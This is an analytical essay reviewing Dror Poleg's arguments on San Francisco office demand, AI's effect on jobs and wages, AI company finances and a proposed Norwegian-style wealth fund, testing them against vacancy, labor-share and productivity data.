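San Francisco is a good place to test this, because few cities lost more office tenants and none has gained more from AI. When the article appeared, the vacancy rate had just reached a record 36.8%, according to Axios' *SF office vacancy rate hits new high but expected to decline* (2024). Property firms measure vacancy differently, so a comparison over time has to use one firm's figures. The table uses the firms' own reports where possible, including CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q1 2026* (2026) and Cresa's *Q2 2026 San Francisco Office Occupiers Guide* (2026). For Cushman & Wakefield, the 2024 figure is from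 Fox Business' *San Francisco office vacancies hit all-time high despite AI boom*, and the 2026 figure is from PwC's *Markets to Watch*, whose average rent matches Cushman & Wakefield's to the cent. The Colliers figures are from The Frisc's *How SF's AI boom could sideline downtown housing*.

| Property firm | Earlier vacancy rate | Vacancy rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRE | 36.9% (third quarter of 2024, the peak) | 30.4% (first quarter) |
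| Cushman & Wakefield | 34.5% (second quarter of 2024) | 29.3% (third quarter) |
| Colliers | 31% (the peak) | 28% (around midyear) |
| Cresa | 32.3% (second quarter of 2025) | 26.5% (second quarter) |

All four show a real recovery, and Cresa attributes it to leasing, since owners have converted almost no offices into housing. In the first quarter of 2026, occupied space grew by 2.3 million square feet, the most CBRE had ever recorded there. PwC reported in the third quarter that new leasing was on pace to pass the record set in 2014. Evidently, a booming industry can still fill offices even when its work is almost entirely digital. OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased roughly a million square feet in the city over two years, according to Fortune (2026). Poleg expected growing AI companies to move away from a central office. Neither company has done so, though they may also be hiring elsewhere.

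The city's offices are still far from full. The vacancy rate was 4.7% in the second quarter of 2019 (Hoodline, 2025). According to The Real Deal's *AI boom fuels San Francisco's latest office leasing achievement* (2025), AI companies had 7 million square feet, or 12% of all occupied offices, which implies a total stock of about 88 million. Getting back to 4.7% would then mean filling another 22 or 23 million square feet, which would take about two and a half years at the record pace of early 2026 and nearly seven at the average pace since the peak.

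The recovery also depends heavily on one industry. AI companies signed 58% of the space leased in the first quarter, by CBRE's count. The best buildings have direct vacancy of 10.3% and rents above $105 a square foot, according to Cushman & Wakefield, while the citywide average rent is about $73. Poleg had allowed for something like this in October 2023, when he asked whether the AI boom was good or bad for cities and offices and answered "Yes", implying that it was both.

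San Francisco therefore weakens the article's claim of "forever" more than the rest of its argument. Economic growth does not fill offices as reliably as it did before 2020, and a city with more than a quarter of its office space empty can still lose tax revenue. But demand can rise quickly when companies with money want their employees together. A proper test of whether the relationship between economic growth and office demand has broken would compare the NAIOP model's forecasts with national demand over several more years.

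### Inequality as the wrong target

Poleg gave his view of how societies should share the gains from technology in *It's Time to Rethink Inequality*, published in December 2024. He wrote that efforts to reduce inequality were failing because people were trying to hold on to the twentieth century instead of embracing the abundance of the twenty-first. He had put the idea more bluntly in October 2023, arguing that inequality could not be eliminated but could be made irrelevant.

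This follows from his superstar argument. If technology will keep concentrating income whatever governments do, it makes sense to worry less about the income gap and more about what people at the bottom can afford. A recorded lecture costs almost nothing to copy, so rich and poor students can watch the same one.

Homes near good jobs cannot be copied that way. When buyers compete for a limited number of them, a rise in some people's incomes makes the others worse off even if their own pay has not changed. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the AI boom was bringing workers and money to San Francisco faster than the housing market could absorb them. In July 2024 Poleg had urged cities to make it easier to build homes and to convert offices into them. The Frisc describes one downtown site whose new owners bought it at a huge discount and are planning an office-only tower.

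## The nonlinear economy and the future of jobs, 2025 and 2026

### An economy that works like show business

Poleg's essays on pay, luck and inequality share the premise that a few successes now bring in most of the rewards. He gave a general explanation in *The Nonlinear Economy*, published in March 2025. Fifty years ago, he wrote, about 90% of the assets of the large American companies in the S&P 500 were physical things such as car parts and raw materials. Now about 90% are intangible, such as software, brands, data and stories.

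Poleg calls an economy nonlinear when results are out of proportion to the effort or capital put in. A soap factory that doubles its ingredients and running time makes about twice as much soap, but a record label that doubles its spending may get a worldwide hit or nothing, and what produced its last hit may not work again. He argues that even cars, hotels and military drones now owe much of their value to software and stories, so the uncertainty of show business governs "all business". Cities, companies and management methods, however, are still based on the assumption that more work brings more reward.

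The 90% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it reflects share prices as well as methods of production. Poleg described it more accurately that July in *Are We in a Bubble?*, where he compared the book value of physical assets with what investors pay for the companies. Suppose a company owns $10 million of machinery and the stock market values the company at $20 million, so half of its value is intangible. If its share price rises fivefold, the intangible part becomes 90%, even if the company still makes the same product in the same way.

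"All business" is also too broad. Poleg acknowledges that companies still make soap and cars by repeatable processes, and most factory and hospital workers are paid for their hours. His thesis fits founders, investors and performers better than employees, although employees can lose their jobs when a company's bet fails.

Poleg distrusts forecasts because of his thesis that the same effort can produce wildly different results, which makes every confident answer a bet that will probably lose. He compares this to roulette, where nobody can predict the next number, but a player can learn the rules, make smaller bets, pool money with others, choose a European wheel because its odds are better, or leave. The comparison is limited because every roulette bet loses money on average, and smaller bets only make the money last longer. His advice works only where some of the available bets are good.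 He also still makes forecasts himself. His biography invites readers to explore his "past and current predictions", and his essays on jobs contain several firm ones.

### Too busy to take your job

In September 2023, in *The Irony of Automation*, Poleg asked whether AI might free software, rather than people, from dull tasks. *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*, from May 2025, gave an economic reason why it might. Advanced AI uses a great deal of energy, and Poleg expects extra energy to determine whose missile defenses work, whose trades make money and whose advertisements reach customers. Using that energy to sort email means giving up something more valuable, so people will keep the routine work and even take some of it back from computers. He called this "Poleg's Paradox".

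The reasoning is a version of comparative advantage, the principle that a worker can be worth employing even at a task a machine does better, if the machine has more valuable uses. The economist Noah Smith had applied it to AI and scarce computing power in a widely read blog post in March 2024.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Poleg's. Suppose an hour of a bookkeeper's work is worth $20 to a business, and an "AI-hour" is the amount of computing that can do the same work. If the AI-hour can earn $100 elsewhere, its owner will not rent it out for $20, and the bookkeeper keeps the job. If its next-best use is worth only $5, the owner will accept anything above $5. The bookkeeper may still find work, but the pay cannot stay above about $5. Scarce computing therefore protects a wage only while its other uses are worth more than that wage.

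Falling costs weaken this protection. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If all of that fall came from using less computing for each task, the computing in the example could do 13 hours of bookkeeping after a year. If it still earned $100 elsewhere, the ceiling on the bookkeeper's pay would drop from $100 to about $7.70 an hour, and after another year to about 60 cents. To protect the $20 wage, the same computing would have to earn $260 elsewhere after one year and $3,380 after two. Some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and price competition, so the ceiling would drop more slowly than this.

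Poleg anticipated the objection that older or weaker models could do trivial tasks cheaply, and replied that the energy would still be worth more in finance or war. His strongest example is an arms race, in which each side needs more computing because the other side has more, and better algorithms make computing more useful to both. But his argument requires this to hold for nearly all computing, indefinitely. Most uses have diminishing returns, and a task that needs almost no energy would divert very little from missile defense.

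The idea that people will take work back from ordinary software is much harder to defend. In July 2025 Poleg told Keen that society might take electricity away even from people using Excel. A 50-watt laptop uses about a cent's worth of electricity an hour at ordinary household prices. If doing without it added one hour of work at $20, electricity would have to cost more than $400 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 2,000 times what households pay, for giving up the laptop to save money.

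The case for expecting computing to be scarce for a while is stronger. In November 2025 Poleg pointed out on Bluesky that Google wanted to double its AI infrastructure every six months, faster than energy capacity could grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, argues that rising prices would drive out many current uses, such as generating short videos. He also warns that predictions of scarcity have often been wrong, citing the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who lost a 1980 bet that metals would become more expensive. If computing does become expensive, people will first stop using it for whatever earns the least per unit of computing. They would give up cheap AI videos well before AI bookkeeping, and would be unlikely to hire anyone to make the videos by hand.

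Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who studies automation, used a formal model to reach a similar conclusion about jobs but a much less optimistic one about pay. Fortune described his paper in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his model can do any human work given enough computing. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks that the economy needs to keep growing, such as energy production and science, and "supplementary" tasks, such as hospitality and live performance. AI eventually does all the bottleneck tasks, while people may keep much of the supplementary work because replacing them is not worth the computing.

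In Restrepo's model, people earn what it would cost to replace them with computing. Growth comes from adding more computing, so wages stop rising with the economy and labor's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo called his paper *We Won't Be Missed* because the economy would keep growing even if people stopped working. Poleg concluded that human labor would become "essential again".

Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn more than before AGI, since they could otherwise retreat to an economy without AI and produce what they do now. This depends on people keeping the land, energy and tools they would need, and Poleg's essay gives a reason to worry that they might not. He writes that food, land and energy have historically gone to the most productive, even where a broader distribution might have seemed fairer. If AI can outbid people for electricity, a bookkeeper might keep the job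 and still become poorer.

Poleg acknowledged that his scenario had not happened. In a postscript, he said he had written the essay with Claude and ChatGPT, and that if AI could still help with newsletters, it was "not yet too busy to take anyone's job".

### Canned musicians

Seven months later, Poleg was more pessimistic about what AI would do to jobs. *Who Will Get Canned in 2026?* revised a Twitter thread he had posted in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, which had just gone viral again. He uses "canning" to mean turning a human skill into a cheap recorded or automated version. The term comes from "canned music", the musicians' union's insult for recorded sound.

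In 1927, about 24,000 musicians accompanied silent films in theaters in the United States and Canada. *The Jazz Singer* introduced audiences to talking pictures that year, and by 1930 some 7,200 of the musicians, or 30%, had lost their jobs. In New York and Cincinnati, between half and three-quarters of musicians were unemployed. Their union spent the equivalent of $10 million on a campaign against recorded sound. Its president predicted that audiences would not always accept "soulless, synthetic music", and a Chicago critic wrote that films were a long way from duplicating living musicians.

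Poleg answers that films never had to duplicate the musicians. Recorded music was cheaper, reached far more people and was good enough for most of them. A company that asks whether AI can do everything an employee does may therefore be asking the wrong question, since customers may accept a different and cheaper product. The jobs also disappeared quickly, although the Depression had begun by 1930 and probably put some musicians out of work as well. The figures cover only theaters, so they leave out any jobs musicians found in radio or recording.

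Poleg had earlier concluded from this history that recording made music scalable. A union advertisement complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theaters. By the end of 2025, however, he thought scalability was becoming a "secondary concern", because AI increasingly did the work itself, including first drafts of code, visual design and video editing. He expected that everything people can do would have a canned version, and that human work would survive mainly as a premium experience, as live music has.

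The musicians are better evidence for the older lesson, because someone still had to compose and perform each soundtrack, and technology only multiplied the audience. An AI program that writes new music on request removes the performer as well. The history shows how fast customers can accept a substitute, but it tells us little about what happens when even those 300 musicians aren't needed.

Poleg tried to reconcile canning with his earlier argument in one sentence, adding that people would sometimes take jobs that AI and electricity were "too busy to handle". The two arguments fit together only if one separates tasks by how much computing each repetition needs. A theater can play a soundtrack thousands of times for almost nothing, and an AI model can write a bookkeeping program once that then runs on an ordinary laptop, so scarce energy does not protect those jobs. It may protect work that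 needs fresh reasoning and a lot of computing every time, but such work is often valuable, and Poleg himself says society will want to save its computing for valuable work. That leaves people a narrower range of work than the title of the May essay suggests: work that is hard to record, takes AI a lot of computing and is not very important, together with anything that customers specifically want from a human being.

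### The jobless boom

In February 2026 Poleg applied the argument of his Atlantic article to the whole country. He used "jobless boom" to mean economic growth without the hiring and office demand that once came with it. *Welcome To The Jobless Boom* cites a Bloomberg report that the American economy grew 2.7% in 2025 while employment barely increased. Bloomberg compared this to the "jobless recovery" of the early 2000s, which ended when hiring caught up. Poleg thought the change was permanent and wrote that output and employment were "not going to reconverge", at least through the old mechanisms.

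He based this on a comparison of Google and Anthropic. In 2004, he wrote, Google needed 2,500 employees to produce $1 billion in annual revenue, while Anthropic now had revenue of $14 billion a year with the same number. But Google's annual report for 2004 gives revenue of about $3.2 billion and about 3,000 employees, or slightly more than $1 million per employee. Anthropic's figure is $5.6 million per employee, so the gap is about fivefold before inflation, not fourteenfold. The $14 billion is also a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year and so exceeds the past year's revenue when a company is growing fast. And Anthropic depends on chipmakers, builders and data-center operators whose employees are not on its payroll. The difference is still large, but a comparison of two technology companies cannot show how the whole economy now turns work into output.

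Figures from late 2026 support part of his case. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and business investment in AI explained part of an upward revision, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income that quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI did not start the decline, as workers' share had been drifting down since the 1970s, but the figure is consistent with Poleg's claim that people can feel left behind while the economy grows.

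The evidence on employment is less favorable to him. When output grows and hours of work do not, output per hour rises just as fast. If AI were weakening the link between growth and work further each year, productivity growth should be speeding up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. On Labor Day 2026, Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that human labor was "alive and well". Poleg's essay does not consider that employment can also stall because fewer people are available to work, for instance when immigration falls or a large generation retires.

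Young office workers have the clearest reason to worry. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The institute found some evidence that AI was reducing demand for them, but no collapse in employment overall. Researchers still disagree about the cause. A 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, cites one study in which unemployment rose less in the occupations most exposed to AI. In another, job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022. Interest rates had been rising since March of that year, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of it.

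Poleg's more recent work is more careful than the February essay. He has built a website of regularly updated charts, and in August 2026 he combined ten of them in *Deep Dives* to argue that software companies' revenue growth has brought far fewer new jobs since 2022. Another chart, *The Displacement Spread*, shows that job advertisements for software developers have fallen much further than job advertisements in general. In *Is AI Spending Replacing Hiring?* he reports that capital spending at four large cloud-computing companies has risen 398% since 2021, while their headcount has risen 3% and American advertisements for software developers have fallen 28%. He says this "does not prove substitution". *Tech employment growth by segment* shows employment rising in some technology industries and falling in others. Poleg does not appear to have written about AI safety, and the closest his recent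 interviews come to the subject is a one-minute segment titled "AI Slips Control" on The Jacob Shapiro Podcast's *Warp Speed for Everything*.

### Bubbles and an oil fund for technology

Poleg argued in *Are We in a Bubble?* that in a nonlinear economy, nobody can tell a bubble from a sensible bet until the bubble pops. A carmaker can discount unsold cars or scrap them for parts, which sets a rough minimum for their value, and they will never be worth ten times what they cost. The value of a chip design or a network of users has no such limits. He accepted that revenue and cash flow are real, but thought the range of possible outcomes was too wide to turn them into a price.

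He was more definite about individual companies. In June 2025, in *Today It’s Cheating, Tomorrow It’s Fair*, he compared AI companies to WeWork in the 2010s, because customers loved the product but the companies could not supply it at a profit. He expected some bankruptcies and thought Google and Meta were better placed, since their existing businesses could pay for the investment. That September, in *Is OpenAI the New WeWork?*, he wrote that OpenAI was currently much worse. It had taken in $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and lost $13.5 billion. WeWork could use its leases for years, while an AI model goes out of date within months, and users can switch to a competitor far more easily than office tenants can. In OpenAI's favor, its research might produce a breakthrough that changed the cost of all software.

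Poleg said he would not invest at a valuation of $500 billion, because even growth to $10 trillion would return only 20 times the money. If the investment would either grow 20-fold or become worthless, a one-in-20 chance of success would be enough to break even on average, so he presumably thought the chance was smaller. His refusal is consistent with his view that nobody can calculate the right price, because he only had to judge that the best case was too small for the risk.

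His claim that AI companies could not make money now needs qualifying. Anthropic had an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). In June 2025, Poleg had expected the company to earn $3 billion that year.

Poleg proposes a Norwegian model for the wealth that such companies create. Norway taxes oil profits heavily and saves much of the money in a national investment fund. He described the idea in the February 2026 essay, in material from his original draft for The Atlantic that did not appear in print. Cities would tax the profits of innovation "meaningfully" and put a large share into an independent fund that the government of the day could not raid. The fund would invest for the long term, hold reserves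 and pay for education, healthcare and infrastructure. In an interview with Wealthion, a financial media company, he proposed a "Norwegian-style" solution to ensure that technology benefits more than the top 1%.

A fund of this kind would suit an unpredictable economy, because it saves the proceeds of a good decade for a bad one. But software companies can move easily, as Poleg's own work on remote work explains, whereas oil companies that leave Norway cannot take the oil fields with them. A national tax would be harder to escape than a city's. Taxing profits would also raise little from companies that are losing money, however much their shares are worth, so a public fund might need to own shares in them. Restrepo's alternative is to treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. One advantage of this approach is that data centers are harder to move than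 headquarters.

### All Swans Are Black

Poleg's advice for individuals is due in *All Swans Are Black*, a 600-page book that Macmillan Business, an imprint of Pan Macmillan, has announced for March 11, 2027. The publisher also lists a 336-page second edition for July 1. The synopsis repeats the thesis of *The Nonlinear Economy* and adds four rules. Readers should leave slack to survive bad periods and respond to sudden opportunities, and make asymmetrical bets, with small possible losses and large possible gains. They should also look for recurring patterns without worrying too much about causes, and "stay hungry", on the assumption that what brought success today will not be enough tomorrow.

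In the title, Poleg responds to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who used "black swan" for a rare, unpredicted event that has very large effects and is explained only afterwards. Poleg claims that such events have become the rule. Taleb had already partly made this argument in *The Black Swan* (2007), where he contrasted things like height, which vary within narrow limits, with things like book sales, where one case can outweigh all the others. He also recommended that most people choose professions that pay by the hour over scalable ones, because scalable professions produce a few giants and many failures. The first two rules resemble his advice in *Antifragile* (2012) to keep spare capacity and make bets with small losses and large possible gains. Poleg adds the historical claim that the growth of intangible assets has spread these conditions from a few fields to the whole economy.

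The rule about patterns is harder to reconcile with Taleb's ideas. One of his best-known examples is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days. The pattern has never failed, so the turkey is most confident just before Thanksgiving, when it is killed. Poleg evidently knows the story, since his archive includes a November 2024 post called "Black Swans & Cranberry Sauce: A Thanksgiving Tale". He may have based the rule on Medallion, a hedge fund he admires for trading strategies that embrace uncertainty. A fund can test a pattern on thousands of small trades and survive when the pattern stops working, but someone choosing a degree or a career gets only a few attempts and needs to know why a pattern holds to guess whether it will last.

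Keeping slack and making cheap bets also cost money. Someone with a year's savings can try three business ideas and go back to a job if they all fail, but someone living paycheck to paycheck can't afford to try even one. The rules will be most useful to people who already have some protection from failure, unless something like the Norwegian-style fund provides it for everyone else.
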